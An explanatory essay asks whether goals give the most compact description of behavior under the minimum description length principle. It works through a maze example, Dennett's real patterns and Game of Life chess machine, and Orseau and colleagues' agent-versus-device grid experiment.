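# Goals as the most compact description of goal-directed behavior

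## The argument that goals are the shortest description of behavior

Suppose a person walks to the railway station each morning by different streets. An observer could describe this behavior by listing the turns, such as left at the bakery and right at the church on Monday, then straight past the bakery and over the footbridge on Tuesday. The observer could also say that the person wants to reach the station, knows the neighborhood, takes a fairly direct way and sometimes wanders. The list grows with every new route, while the description based on the goal hardly grows and also covers the morning when workmen close a street.

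A *goal-based description* of behavior specifies the actor's goal and knowledge, a procedure that turns them into actions (the *planner*), and an allowance for errors. A *surface description* maps the current or recent situation directly to the next action, without mentioning a goal. Examples are the list of turns and a habit such as "at the bakery, go left". Both kinds of description describe a *policy*, the full mapping from situations to actions, whatever produces it.

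When something acts toward a goal, stating the goal may take fewer bits than listing its actions. If so, a predictor that gives more weight to shorter explanations should come to explain such behavior by goals. This statistical idea is related to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the practice of predicting a thing by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. It interests AI researchers because, as MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) write in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, many concerns about harm from AI depend on the pursuit of goals. The rival view is that habits, common sequences and other surface patterns predict most of the same behavior equally well and take fewer bits to describe.

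### Counting in bits

We need a common unit to compare the length of a list of turns with the length of a statement about a station. The minimum description length principle, which the information theorist Jorma Rissanen developed from 1978 on, uses the number of symbols needed to write the data down. Any regularity in the data makes it possible to use fewer symbols. Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* illustrates this with sequences of 10,000 binary digits. A one-line program can print a sequence that repeats 0001 throughout. The shortest program for a sequence of fair coin tosses almost certainly has to quote it in full. A sequence with about four times as many 0s as 1s lies in between, and can be compressed to a fraction of its length. Most behavior is presumably like this third sequence, in that it follows a pattern with exceptions.

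For a hypothesis H and data D, the *description length* is the sum

L(H) + L(D|H),

where L(H) is the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis and L(D|H) the number needed to correct its errors on the data. When the hypothesis gives probabilities, L(D|H) equals −log₂ P(D|H). This is the *log loss*: an action to which the hypothesis gave probability 1/2 costs one bit, an action with probability 1/8 costs three, and an action it predicted with certainty costs nothing. The costs of successive actions add up.

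MacDermott and colleagues illustrate the second term with a mouse in the middle of a grid. The mouse sees cheese to its left or right and heads toward it eight times out of ten. Predicting its moves by coin flip takes one bit per move. Assuming that the mouse is after the cheese, and allowing for its actual error rate, takes 0.72 bits per move, a reduction of 0.28. (The paper uses natural logarithms and gets 0.19.) For a mouse that never errs, the reduction is the full bit. But these reductions are relative to pure chance. The surface rule "move to the side where the cheese is", with the same allowance for errors, predicts the moves exactly as well, so only L(H) can decide between the two hypotheses.

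To turn lengths into probabilities, let a hypothesis start with probability 2^−L(H), so that each extra bit halves it. This is a *simplicity-weighted prior*. Such weights never add up to more than one if no hypothesis has a code that begins another's, a condition that Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) review in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* under the name of Kraft's inequality. Bayes's rule makes the *posterior*, the probability of the hypothesis after the data, proportional to the prior times P(D|H), which is 2 to the power of minus the total length. For two hypotheses with total lengths T₁ and T₂ everything else cancels:

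P(H₁|D) / P(H₂|D) = 2^(T₂ − T₁).

A description one bit shorter than its rival is twice as probable, and one ten bits shorter is 1,024 times as probable. Vitányi and Li (2008) derive the principle in the same way in *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity*. They take the negative logarithm of Bayes's rule, so the most probable hypothesis is the one with the smallest sum of the negative logarithms of its prior and its likelihood.

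How firm the odds are depends on L(H), which depends on the language used to write hypotheses. Grünwald notes that there is only one reasonable code for L(D|H), while the same hypothesis can be very long under one code for hypotheses and quite short under another. For example, goals take less code to describe in a programming language with a built-in command for finding shortest paths. A theorem limits this effect by showing that, for any two general-purpose languages, the lengths of the shortest programs differ by at most a constant, however long the data. The constant hardly matters with a lot of data, but it could decide the comparison if the data cover only a week of walks to the station.

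Grünwald also holds that preferring short hypotheses is a strategy for learning from limited data, not a claim that the world is simple. Reading 2^−L(H) as a degree of belief is a stronger claim. Even when one hypothesis has a high posterior, the predictor should still take the others into account. Vitányi and Li take a coin that lands heads with probability either 1/3 or 2/3, and suppose that the evidence makes 1/3 twice as likely as 2/3. The best single hypothesis gives the next toss a 1/3 probability of heads, but the best prediction is the weighted average, 4/9. A predictor considering both a goal and a habit averages in the same way, and "coming to explain behavior by goals" means that nearly all of the weight has moved to goal-based descriptions.

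### The argument and the counterclaim

With these pieces the argument runs as follows.

1. Much of the behavior that a predictor meets comes from things that seek goals: people on their way somewhere, players trying to win, animals looking for food.
2. A goal and a planner together reproduce many of their actions. "To the station" yields a turn at every corner in town, including corners where nobody has yet seen the walker.
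3. Stating the goal and the planner takes fewer bits than listing the actions, because the planner costs its bits once and serves for every goal, while the list needs new entries for each.
4. By the odds formula, every bit saved doubles the odds. As such data pile up, a simplicity-weighted prior therefore comes to favor the goal-based description.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that a goal is shorter than a list of what the system does, which is not true of every system. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three examples of Dennett's. Saying that a falling stone "wants to reach the ground" does not explain its parabolic path, which Newton's laws give directly. For a thermostat, the rule "heat when the temperature is below the setting" and the goal "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally short. The policy network in AlphaGo, the Go-playing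 program, picks strong moves without looking ahead. A mechanical description of it consists mostly of an enormous list of numerical weights, while "it wants to win at Go" is one line. A short description does not by itself indicate a goal, since a machine that always presses the same button can also be described very briefly. The goal must be short too, because some goal fits any behavior.

The counterclaim is that, although people and animals seek things, a bare list of actions is not the only alternative to describing their goals. A good surface description also compresses their behavior. If the walker takes the same street four mornings out of five, the rule "at the bakery, go left" predicts most of the turns in a few bits, without a map of the town or a procedure for searching it. Such a rule may even predict better than a goal does. People plan imperfectly, and a goal-based description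 incurs log loss for each departure from the efficient route, whereas a description of habits may capture the departures that recur.

In *Homo Heuristicus*, Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) give an everyday example of this view: a baseball outfielder catching a ball. Once the ball is high, a fielder who runs so that his angle of gaze stays constant will arrive where it comes down, without having to calculate its trajectory. Gigerenzer and Brighton point to simple heuristics like this, which humans share with other animals, instead of the traditional view that the fielder behaves as if he had solved a set of differential equations for the ball's flight. They trace that tradition to an inflated picture of the mind as all-knowing and able to compute anything.

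Compression itself can lead to habits. *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2022) treats an agent's policy π as the data and a simpler policy π₀ as the model, and trains the agent to maximize its expected reward minus a multiple of the description length L(π₀) + L(π|π₀). The simpler policy captures as much of the behavior as an algorithmically simple form allows, and the paper likens it to the habit system in psychology. But both policies are recurrent neural networks with the same perceptual inputs, so the experiment did not compare a habit with an explicit goal and planner.

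For AI systems, the essay *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* argues the counterclaim most forcefully. It says an AI learns "contextually-activated heuristics", which humans may or may not sum up as a goal afterwards. One reason it gives, which bears on description length, is that machinery able to pursue any goal has to carry information that is useless for the current goal, and cannot take shortcuts that suit only that goal. This reason concerns what training builds inside a network, and the essay allows that a goal may still "compactly" explain the behavior from outside. But an observer who explains behavior by a goal also has to describe general machinery, because the planner adds bits to the description.

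The essay also objects that "simple" is ambiguous. If it means "short in a language that gives short codes to likely hypotheses", then simplicity is just likelihood under another name and can't be used to argue for it. I think this objection is better than the essay's first, but it has a known remedy, which is to fix the language before looking at the data, state the planner's description length openly, and test how much the answer changes when that length changes.

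It is unclear whether the argument carries over to trained neural networks, because nobody explicitly builds a simplicity-weighted prior into them. Yang and colleagues say researchers still debate whether Occam-style reasoning holds for networks with enough capacity to memorize their training data, but their own evidence is encouraging. They computed how many more bits it takes to encode the training labels while the network is still learning them than it takes with the finished network. On two standard image datasets, this number correlated with the generalization gap at 0.9 or higher. This result links compression to generalization in image recognition, but it does not show that networks find goals in behavior.

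### A maze with 400 cells

A made-up example shows how the totals change. A walker moves through a loop-free maze of 400 cells, so exactly one route joins any two cells. The walker can try four moves from each cell. It heads for one goal cell and later for another, and it never makes a mistake. An observer sees the move it makes from every cell for every goal.

A full table of moves takes log₂ 4 = 2 bits for each of the maze's 400 cells, or 800 bits per goal. The goal-based description takes log₂ 400 ≈ 8.6 bits to name each goal cell, plus an assumed 2,000 bits, counted once, for the planner, a routine that finds the way through the maze. The table is shorter for one goal (800 bits against 2,009) and for two (1,600 against 2,017), but longer from the third goal on. For three goals it takes 2,400 bits against 2,026, and by the odds formula this 374-bit difference gives odds of 2^374 to 1 in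 favor of the goal-based description.

However, the full table is a poor surface description, because most cells of a maze lie in corridors where there is nothing to decide. With the rule "follow the corridor", only the junctions need entries. If there are 60 junctions, each with three ways to go, an entry takes log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, and the table for each goal takes about 95 bits instead of 800.

| Goals observed | Full table | Corridor rule and junctions | Goals and planner |
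|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 95 | 2,009 |
| 2 | 1,600 | 190 | 2,017 |
| 3 | 2,400 | 285 | 2,026 |
| 10 | 8,000 | 951 | 2,086 |
| 23 | 18,400 | 2,187 | 2,199 |
| 24 | 19,200 | 2,282 | 2,207 |

The crossover moves from the third goal to the twenty-fourth, and it is abrupt. After 23 goals, the corridor rule is 12 bits shorter than the planner, which makes it about 3,000 times as probable. After one more goal, the planner is 75 bits shorter, which makes it more than 10^22 times as probable.

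The goal-based description makes up its initial disadvantage in length because the junction entries depend on one another. There are 3^60 ways to fill in 60 entries, but a walker with a destination can produce at most 400 of them. A description that uses the corridor rule has to specify one of the 3^60 possibilities every time, while one that uses the planner only has to specify one of the 400.

The figures rest on generous assumptions. They include no bits for the map, which both descriptions use, or for the corridor rule, including whatever it needs to start and stop the walker. The observer is assumed to see the walker's move at every cell, whereas a real observer would see only a few routes, and many corners only once. The walker is also assumed to make no mistakes. If it went wrong at one cell in twenty, the goal-based description would need another 146 bits per goal to correct the errors,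 and would become shorter than the full table at the fourth goal instead of the third.

The number of distinct goals in the data matters more than the number of walks. A thousand walks to the same cell still count as one goal, and with one goal the corridor rule stays more than 1,900 bits shorter however many walks are added. The crossover also depends on how many bits it takes to describe the planner. At 500 bits, the goal-based description would become shorter than the corridor rule at the sixth goal, and at 5,000 bits only at the fifty-eighth. The quality of the surface description matters too. With the planner held at 2,000 bits, replacing a bad surface description with a decent one delayed the crossover by 21 goals, so a finding that goals beat a lookup table is weak evidence that goals are the shortest description until someone has tried a better alternative than the table.

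### Length, computation and changed conditions

A shorter description of behavior can take more computation to use. A planner has to search for a move that a table would give in one step. The search is trivial in a maze of 400 cells, but a Go program that tries every continuation would take far too long to finish, even though it is short to write. *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) constructs decision problems from logical formulas in which very simple circuits compute the rewards and the effects of each action. It proves that deciding which action is best in these problems is NP-complete, meaning that no known method does it quickly in every case. *On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports a similar gap for a broad class of problems, where small circuits of fixed depth can compute the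 rules and the rewards, but circuits of fixed depth that compute the long-run value of each action must be exponentially large.

A predictor with little time may therefore do better with the longer surface description. Orseau and colleagues discuss a prior that takes this into account, the speed prior, which penalizes a hypothesis for running time as well as length. They warn that if the prior penalizes surface descriptions for their computation but not goal-based ones for their planning, everything may start to look like an agent. They suggest doubling the penalty for the goal's bits to compensate.

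Two descriptions that fit the old data equally well can disagree about new situations. Suppose someone knocks a hole through a wall of the maze. Given the new map, the planner produces the shortcut with no extra bits, while the junction table has no entry for the opening. Whether the shortcut is the right prediction depends on the walker. A commuter who plans her route each morning will use a new footbridge as soon as she hears of it, but one who follows habit may walk past it for months. Grünwald's argument for simple hypotheses concerns future data from the same source, so it may not fully apply once a new footbridge has changed the source.

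## Dennett's noisy patterns and the chess player in the Game of Life

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) compared descriptions by their length, the computation they need and the errors they make, in order to work out whether beliefs are real. He defended a milder realism than the view that beliefs exist as viruses do, and compared a belief to a center of gravity. Nobody can find a center of gravity by cutting an object open, but taking it into account improves predictions. Philosophers had generally assumed that beliefs must either exist as viruses do or be imaginary.

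Dennett distinguishes three ways to predict what something will do. Someone playing against a chess computer could take the *physical stance* and calculate the currents in its circuits from the laws of physics. She could take the *design stance*, reading its program and assuming that the parts work as designed. Or she could take the *intentional stance* and assume that it wants to win, knows the position and will find a good move. When the predictions differ, physical ones are more reliable than design ones, and design ones are more reliable than intentional ones, but Dennett adds that the more reliable stance usually takes too much computation to be practical. Orseau and colleagues later built a formal version that compares agents with devices.

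### Bar code with exceptions

To explain when a pattern is real, Dennett begins with six pictures, frames A to F, each with ten rows of ninety dots. A program prints every row in alternating runs of ten black dots and ten white dots, which produces a pattern of five black squares that he calls *bar code*. Random noise then spoils some of the dots. The pattern is almost perfect in frame D, while frames A and C have 25% noise. Frame F looks like nothing but noise, although the same program printed it.

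A *bit map*, which sends a frame dot by dot, takes 900 bits for any frame, including a random one. A much shorter message can describe frame D by stating the bar code and then listing the exceptions, beginning with dots 57 and 88. A noisier frame needs a longer list. For frame F, this kind of message is slightly longer than the bit map because it uses bits to describe a pattern that the exceptions then undo.

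The sender's method of recording exceptions determines how quickly the saving shrinks. The sender can identify each exception by its dot number, which takes log₂ 900 ≈ 9.8 bits, or use a code based on log loss. With 25% noise, each dot that follows the bar code has probability 3/4 and takes 0.42 bits, and each exception takes 2 bits. The figures below leave out the few bits that state the bar code and the noise rate.

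| Noise | Exceptions | Bits if numbered one by one | Bits by log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 88 | 73 |
| 10% | 90 | 883 | 422 |
| 25% | 225 | 2,208 | 730 |
| 50% | 450 | 4,416 | 900 |

At 25% noise, numbering the exceptions takes more than twice as many bits as the bit map, while the better code still saves 170 bits. A sender who knew only how to number the exceptions would wrongly conclude that frames A and C contain no pattern. By Dennett's criterion, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the bit map, whether or not anyone can come up with it. He points out that if someone converted frame B into a string of hexadecimal digits, people could hardly tell it from a random string. The pattern would still be there, because a shorter description can exist even when people's eyes and training don't let them notice the pattern.

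Dennett requires a system for naming frames to work for every possible frame. Otherwise, sender and receiver could get around the criterion by agreeing on names for the six frames, so that the single letter F transmits the whole of frame F. There are 2^900 possible frames, so a name can take as many bits as the bit map itself. This is the same safeguard as fixing the language for hypotheses before looking at the data.

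### Two bettors with different patterns

Dennett then imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next dot in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern with a lot of noise, and allows for the noise when he sets his odds. Brown has found some regularity in what Jones treats as noise. His pattern is much more complicated, but he expects only about 5% errors. Both get rich. Brown calls Jones's pattern a mere appearance. Jones answers that Brown has to work hard for each prediction, and that in the same time he himself can place more bets at good odds. Dennett thinks the choice between them depends on practical matters, such as how dangerous errors are and how much effort one can put into calculation.

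An example in Gładziejewski (2025), *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, shows how easily a bettor can overlook a pattern in the noise. It compares three descriptions of the string 0110111001101110, counting one bit for each digit a description contains and one for each digit it gets wrong. Repeating 01 eight times takes 2 + 10 = 12 bits, repeating 01101111 twice takes 8 + 2 = 10, and quoting the string takes 16. The second description has the lowest total, but both of its errors fall on the last digit of the repeated block. Changing that digit gives 01101110, which reproduces the whole string in 8 bits with no errors.

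Description length can settle more of the quarrel between Jones and Brown than Dennett's story suggests. Suppose that Jones's noise rate is 25% and that Brown's pattern takes 1,000 more bits to state. Jones then needs an average of 0.81 bits per dot, and Brown needs 0.29. Jones's total is shorter for the first 1,905 dots, and Brown's is shorter after that. So for a given code and amount of data, there is a fact about whose total is shorter, and with enough data it is the more accurate bettor's. The sum L(H) + L(D|H) leaves out two things that Jones cares about, the work of calculating and how much more some errors hurt than others.

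Dennett supports his stronger claim, that there may be no fact about who is right, with a second example. Jones and Brown interpret a person, Ella, as having somewhat different beliefs and desires. Their predictions mostly agree. When they differ, each is sometimes right, and neither can find anything in the results that would help him improve. They may even disagree about whether Ella will kill herself. If she does, Jones, who did not expect it, can attribute his failure to noise, just as Brown does when he wrongly predicts that she will order the steak and not the lobster. Dennett accepts that some interpretations are wrong, and that their defenders reveal this by making increasingly far-fetched excuses. But he thinks two interpretations could both be compact and reliable in the long run and still differ on crucial cases, with no deeper fact to settle which is right.

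Such a tie is easily broken, because an advantage of only 0.01 bits per prediction adds up to 10 bits after 1,000 predictions, which gives odds of 1,024 to 1. Even in a perfect tie, an observer does not have to side with Jones or Brown. Suppose they disagree on some yes-or-no questions, where each assigns 90% probability to his own answer and is right half the time. Each needs an average of 1.74 bits per question to encode the correct answer, while an observer who knows both interpretations and assigns 50% to each answer needs one bit. Stating both interpretations takes extra bits, so hedging shortens the total description only after Jones and Brown have disagreed often enough.

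Jones and Brown's disagreement is an early form of the dispute between goals and surface descriptions. "He wants to reach the station" is a pattern of Jones's kind, in which every detour counts as noise. An observer who has noticed that the walker passes the newsagent's on Fridays has a pattern of Brown's kind. The roles can also be reversed, as in the maze of 400 cells, where the corridor rule was the more compact description until the twenty-fourth goal. In Ella's case, both interpretations ascribe beliefs and desires, so a preference for goal-based descriptions would not help us choose between them.

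### A chess player made of cells

Dennett moves from dots to the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Horton Conway devised. It has no players. Each cell of a grid is on or off, and all cells update together, step by step, under one law. A cell with exactly two neighbors on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three is on at the next step, and any other cell is off. Since a cell has eight neighbors, the law covers two states of the cell and nine possible counts of neighbors that are on, which makes 18 cases with one bit for each. Anyone who knows the state of the whole grid can use these 18 bits to predict its future without error.

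Some arrangements behave like objects. A *glider* is a group of five cells that reappears one cell further along a diagonal every four steps, and an *eater* is a group that can destroy a glider and then return to its own shape. Predicting in terms of gliders and eaters is a form of the design stance. It takes far less work than updating every cell, but it is risky because stray debris can break the objects. With enough such parts, one could build a universal Turing machine, a computer that can run any program. Dennett cites the writer William Poundstone's estimate that a self-reproducing machine containing such a computer would need about 10^13 cells. On a screen with cells one millimeter wide, the machine would be three kilometers across.

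Suppose this machine plays chess against itself. A visitor far enough away to see all of it would see a hazy glow. Someone who knew which streams of gliders stood for which moves could predict from the chess position that the next stream would mean "rook takes queen".

| Stance | What the observer must know | Work needed to predict a move | Source of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | The 18-bit law and the state of 10^13 cells | About 10^18 cell updates | None |
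| Design | The machine's program and its current state | Running the chess program | Debris |
| Intentional | The rules of chess, the position and the aim of checkmate | Finding a good move | Debris and bad moves |

Dennett calls the compression stupendous. He compares working out White's best move in one's head with calculating a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand steps, or roughly 10^18 updates. This comparison measures the amount of computation, whereas his criterion for the frames measured the length of a description in bits. A shorter description can still take more computation to use.

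An observer who sees the entire screen can use the 18-bit law to predict the next screen perfectly. The goal-based description needs the rules of chess, a planner, a key for reading gliders as moves and an allowance for errors, and it still leaves most of the cells unpredicted. Judged by length alone, the law is far better, and more data will never change that. A predictor with a simplicity-weighted prior and unlimited computing power would have no reason to use the goal-based description.

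The result changes if the observer sees only a list of the moves. The physical description must then also include the machine's starting state, which takes up to 10^13 bits if she lists every cell, so the goal-based description is far shorter. But this difference is also misleading. The machine consists of a few kinds of parts repeated many times, so its blueprint and chess program would specify the starting state in far fewer bits. With the program, the observer can also predict the machine's blunders, which she would have to add to the goal-based description as individual corrections. The description "it wants checkmate" should therefore be compared with the chess program, and how many bits it saves depends on the program's length.

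Champagne (2013), in *Choosing between the long and short informational routes to psychological explanation*, calls the exact account of every cell the long route and the intentional stance the short one. He compares them with two text messages about a friend, one listing the position and velocity of every particle in her body and the other saying that she is sitting in a certain room. The first is safer, because one can work out the second from it but not the reverse. In Life, though, once the observer has the starting state, later steps on the long route add computation but no bits. Wallace (2024), in *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond*, describes a similar case from physics, a small sealed box of fluid. An account of its roughly 10^24 atoms takes 6 × 10^24 numbers for their positions and velocities, while an account of the fluid takes several smooth functions for quantities such as density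 and temperature.

Prediction from the intentional stance takes little computation, but it introduces errors. Dennett remarks in a footnote that against a chess opponent the stance can usually eliminate only 90% of the legal moves. If a position allows 30 moves, three remain, and an observer who treats these as equally likely saves 3.3 bits per move compared with guessing among all 30. In a game of 40 moves a side, she saves 266 bits. If the planner took 5,000 bits to describe, she would need about 19 games to save that many. Records of human games can be used to check how large these savings are in practice.

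The law of Life is thus an extreme case of a short description that takes a lot of computation to run. The argument that goals are the shortest description holds only when the predictor sees little of the mechanism behind the behavior. If the predictor sees all of it, goals can still be the better choice, but only because they save computation. People who predict other people usually can't see the whole mechanism and lack the computing power to simulate it. Dennett's example is a man who ducks when someone throws a brick at him. Everyone can predict this from what the man sees and wants, though nobody could predict it by tracing the light from the brick to his eye and the chemical signals from there to his muscles.

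### Objections to real patterns

The key for reading gliders as chess moves also takes space to write down. The philosopher Tyler Millhouse considers the complexity of such interpretations in *Really Real Patterns* (2021). According to the Santa Fe Institute, he argues that the more complex the interpretation a pattern requires, the less likely the pattern is to be real. One of his examples is an experiment in which researchers scanned a dead salmon's brain and found a signal that correlated with taking another's social perspective. They had designed the experiment to warn colleagues against reading too much into such data.

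The same danger exists in Life. Someone could write a key that assigns a chess move to each screen in any random sequence and so turns the sequence into a grandmaster game. But if each position allowed 30 moves, this key would take about 4.9 bits per move, the same as a list of the moves. A genuine key has a fixed length and works for every later game. Dennett's reply about naming the frames already rules out the invented key, so I would treat Millhouse's objection as a correction that adds the length of the key to L(H). The correction is small for a walker, whose position anyone can read on a map, but it may be large for 10^13 cells. It applies even when the observer receives a list of moves, because whoever prepared the list had to use the key.

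McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, attacks the criterion itself. Any set of data is the sum of any pattern one likes and a remainder, called noise. Scientists regularly find several patterns in the same data. In measurements of sea level, for example, oceanographers find a bulge at the equator due to the earth's rotation, then hills and valleys due to uneven gravity, and then smaller differences due to tides, currents and wind. Data that scientists discard as noise in one project can be evidence in another. Astronomers studying starlight used to disregard the marks that atmospheric ozone left on their spectra, and a later researcher used the same marks to trace ozone levels through the twentieth century. McAllister concludes that if any pattern is real, all of them are.

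Most of these patterns would fail Dennett's test by a wide margin. A randomly chosen pattern of 900 dots agrees with about half the dots in a bar-code frame, so correcting it takes about 900 bits on top of the 900 or so needed to state it. McAllister therefore has to show that compression is the wrong test. He imagines an experiment in which one cause leaves a pattern that compresses the data best. Then he changes the other causes until an unrelated pattern compresses the new data better. The first cause still leaves its pattern, but the test now selects the other one.

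McAllister also rejects successful prediction as a test of whether a pattern is real, because every pattern is present in later data at some level of noise, and any limit on acceptable noise would be a convention. The philosophers James Ladyman and Don Ross had proposed a stricter rule, which disqualifies a pattern if a more economical one does the same job. McAllister objects that this leaves at most one real pattern in each data set, and that they give no reason to expect only one. Under their rule, a walker's goal and his habits could not both be real patterns in the same walks.

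I think McAllister's example shows something important even if his conclusion goes too far. Suppose the walker is caught in a crowd leaving a stadium. The flow of the crowd now predicts his steps better than his destination does, but he still wants to reach the station. So a surface description can be the shortest one even when the person has a goal. Many small causes, none of them a goal, may also produce movements that a goal describes compactly.

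The example does not show that all patterns are equally good for prediction. McAllister lets scientists choose patterns by their usefulness and denies only that usefulness settles what exists. Wallace, by contrast, holds that a pattern is real to the extent that theories which include it explain well and predict reliably. Some critics invent perverse examples, and Andersen (2024) replies in *Pattern Ontologies At Work* that the bare definition of a pattern was never meant to rule examples in or out. According to the University of Arizona's *Real Patterns in Science and Nature* (2026), Dennett had planned a short response to each chapter of the book in which McAllister's essay appears, but he died before he could write them.

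A pattern that compresses past behavior and has predicted it well may not continue in new conditions, as with the hole in the maze wall. Suppose one Life machine searches for its chess moves, and another has so far made the same moves by looking them up in a table. "It wants checkmate" describes both equally well, but only the first has a way to choose a move in a position missing from the table. This matters for arguments about AI risk, which often concern what a system will do in circumstances where nobody has observed it. A goal's past success in predicting the system's behavior doesn't explain why it should succeed there.

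One reply is to count something as an agent only if a goal also predicts its behavior in new conditions. But the observer still needs reason to believe that a particular system meets this stricter definition, such as knowledge of its internal workings or of the kinds of solutions its training favors. A prior weighted toward simplicity gives a prediction for the new position, but that prediction is only as reliable as the prior.

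Dennett comes close to this problem when he adds a second set of frames, made by a different process. The process starts with black dots scattered around five centers and sharpens the picture by repeated majority votes among neighboring dots. The result looks much like bar code, although the edges of the squares are sometimes a dot or so out of place. He argues that it can be rational to describe both sets as bar code, even for someone with good evidence about which process made each set. This is sensible for storing the frames, but an observer who wants to know what happens if the sharpening stops early needs to know the process. For the two chess machines, she could run the 18-bit law from the new position with enough computing power, and the result would overrule any prediction based on the machine's apparent goals.

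## A moving triangle in a grid world: agent or device

An observer who could run the law of Life would not need goals, but most observers see only a system's inputs and outputs. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau and colleagues work only from a record of these. They turn Dennett's physical and intentional stances into two families of hypotheses about the record, leaving out the design stance. They call a surface description a *device* and a goal-based description an *agent*, and use Bayes's rule to compute the probability that the system is an agent.

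The test world is a grid with walls and four balloons (red, green, blue and magenta) in fixed places. A yellow triangle moves up, down, left or right, one cell at a time, unless a wall blocks it. The experimenter can steer it along any path, so nothing inside the triangle could show whether it wants a balloon, and the calculation uses only the path.

### The two mixtures

In the device family, the triangle's next move depends on its last move and on the kind of cell in front of it, which can be a wall, an empty cell or one of the four balloons. Six kinds of cell and four last moves make 24 contexts. A device is a table that assigns a move to each context, such as "go left if there is a wall ahead and the last move was up". There are 4^24 such tables, or about 3 × 10^14, and writing one out in full takes 48 bits.

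Orseau and colleagues average over all possible probabilities of the four moves in each context, rather than picking a single table. This average, or *mixture*, reduces to a counting rule. If a context has come up n times and the triangle went up k of those times, the mixture gives "up" a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 4) the next time. So each move starts at 1/4, and a move that the triangle made on all of the first five occasions rises to 6/9. Contexts that never come up don't affect the probability that the mixture gives to the triangle's path.

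For the agent family, Orseau and colleagues first work out the best moves toward each balloon from every cell. An agent makes a best move with probability 1 − ε and some other move with probability ε. The agent mixture averages over the four balloons and over all error rates ε from 0 to 1. If every cell has a single best move, a path of T moves with k errors on the way to a given balloon has the probability

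1 / ((T + 1) × C(T, k) × 3^k),

where C(T, k) is the number of ways to place k errors among T moves, and each error could have been any of three moves. A faultless path of 20 moves therefore has probability 1/21. Wherever two moves are equally good, the agent picks either with equal probability, which halves the probability of the path.

Let M_agent and M_device be the probabilities that the two mixtures give to the observed path. With even odds at the start, Bayes's rule gives

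P(agent | path) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device).

Orseau and colleagues report the log loss of each mixture in nats, the unit for natural logarithms (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). When the triangle goes straight to the magenta balloon, the log loss is 18.16 nats for the device mixture and 11.31 for the agent mixture. The difference is 6.85 nats, so the odds that the triangle is an agent are e^6.85, or about 940, to 1.

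A probability suits borderline cases better than a yes-or-no answer. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) note in *Formalising the intentional stance 1* that some writers count thermostats as agents, while others say they only behave as if they were. The formula above should give a thermostat nearly even odds of being an agent. It should classify AlphaGo's policy network as an agent, since the result depends only on what a system does.

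### Six paths

| Path | Device (nats) | Agent (nats) | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | 290 million to 1 for device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 940 to 1 for agent |
| 66 steps to the blue balloon where 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | 98,000 to 1 for agent |
| Following walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | 110 billion to 1 for device |
| Changing goals midway | 64.49 | 30.30 | 7 × 10^14 to 1 for agent |
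| The same path, goal changes not allowed | 64.49 | 92.14 | 10^12 to 1 for device |
| Random moves for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | 12 to 1 for device |

The odds in the last column follow from the two likelihoods. For wall-following, the paper also reports a posterior that corresponds to a gap of 17.24 nats, which doesn't match the 25.46 nats between the likelihoods, but either figure overwhelmingly favors the device.

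The device mixture predicts a circling triangle well because the same few contexts recur. If the triangle turns at every step, the 24 moves after the first fall into four contexts, six in each, and the counting rule gives 17.7 nats, close to the reported 18.01. The agent mixture does worse than assigning every move a probability of 1/4, which gives 34.7 nats, because no balloon explains the circle.

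The detour to the blue balloon shows that a goal can describe behavior well even when many moves are wrong. Unless the triangle bumped into a wall, 51 of its 66 moves must have brought it closer to the balloon and 15 must have taken it further away, an error rate of 23%. The agent mixture still scores 11.49 nats better than the device mixture. Orseau and colleagues say this is because the blue balloon is hard to reach, which makes up for the wasted steps.

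On the fifth path, the triangle heads for one balloon but turns toward the green one before it arrives. If the triangle is assumed to have a single goal for the whole path, the device mixture describes its movement much better. Orseau and colleagues then allow the goal to change at step t with a probability of 1/(t + 1), because psychologists had observed that people often change their minds on the way. A change at step 30 adds about 4.8 nats to the description. If the goal never changes, allowing for a change adds at most ln(t + 1) nats, or 4.1 after 60 steps. On this path it saves 62 nats, which makes the goal-based description better than the device mixture. So a bad score for "it wants the green balloon" may only mean that the observer's goal-based description was too rigid.

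The formula compares only two families, so it can't detect when both describe the moves badly. It gives "device" a probability of 92% for the random path, which neither family describes well. The paper lists how often each move occurred in each context, 99 moves in all, and applying the counting rule to this list does give 141.64 nats for the device mixture. Giving every move a probability of 1/4 would take only 137.24 nats. A third hypothesis, "it moves at random", would therefore beat the device mixture by about 80 to 1.

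### What the test builds in

The comparison leaves out the bits needed to state the agent mixture's map of the grid and the planner that finds its best moves. The agent mixture wins three paths, by 9.9, 16.6 and 49.3 bits. If the map and planner together took 50 bits more to state than the counting rule, the device mixture would win all six. A planner that fits into 50 bits is hard to imagine unless the language already has a command for finding shortest paths. On longer records, the agent mixture's savings could make up for the length of the planner. It saves about a quarter of a bit per step on the detour, so at that rate a 2,000-bit planner would need about 8,000 steps, and probably more, because the device mixture also improves as it learns.

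Orseau and colleagues can reply that they set out to measure how a system looks to an observer with particular background knowledge. If the observer already knows the building and can plan a route through it, that knowledge and skill don't add to the length of the description. This is a fair defense of the 940 to 1 result for such an observer, but the test can't show that goals are the shortest description for an observer who starts with no background knowledge.

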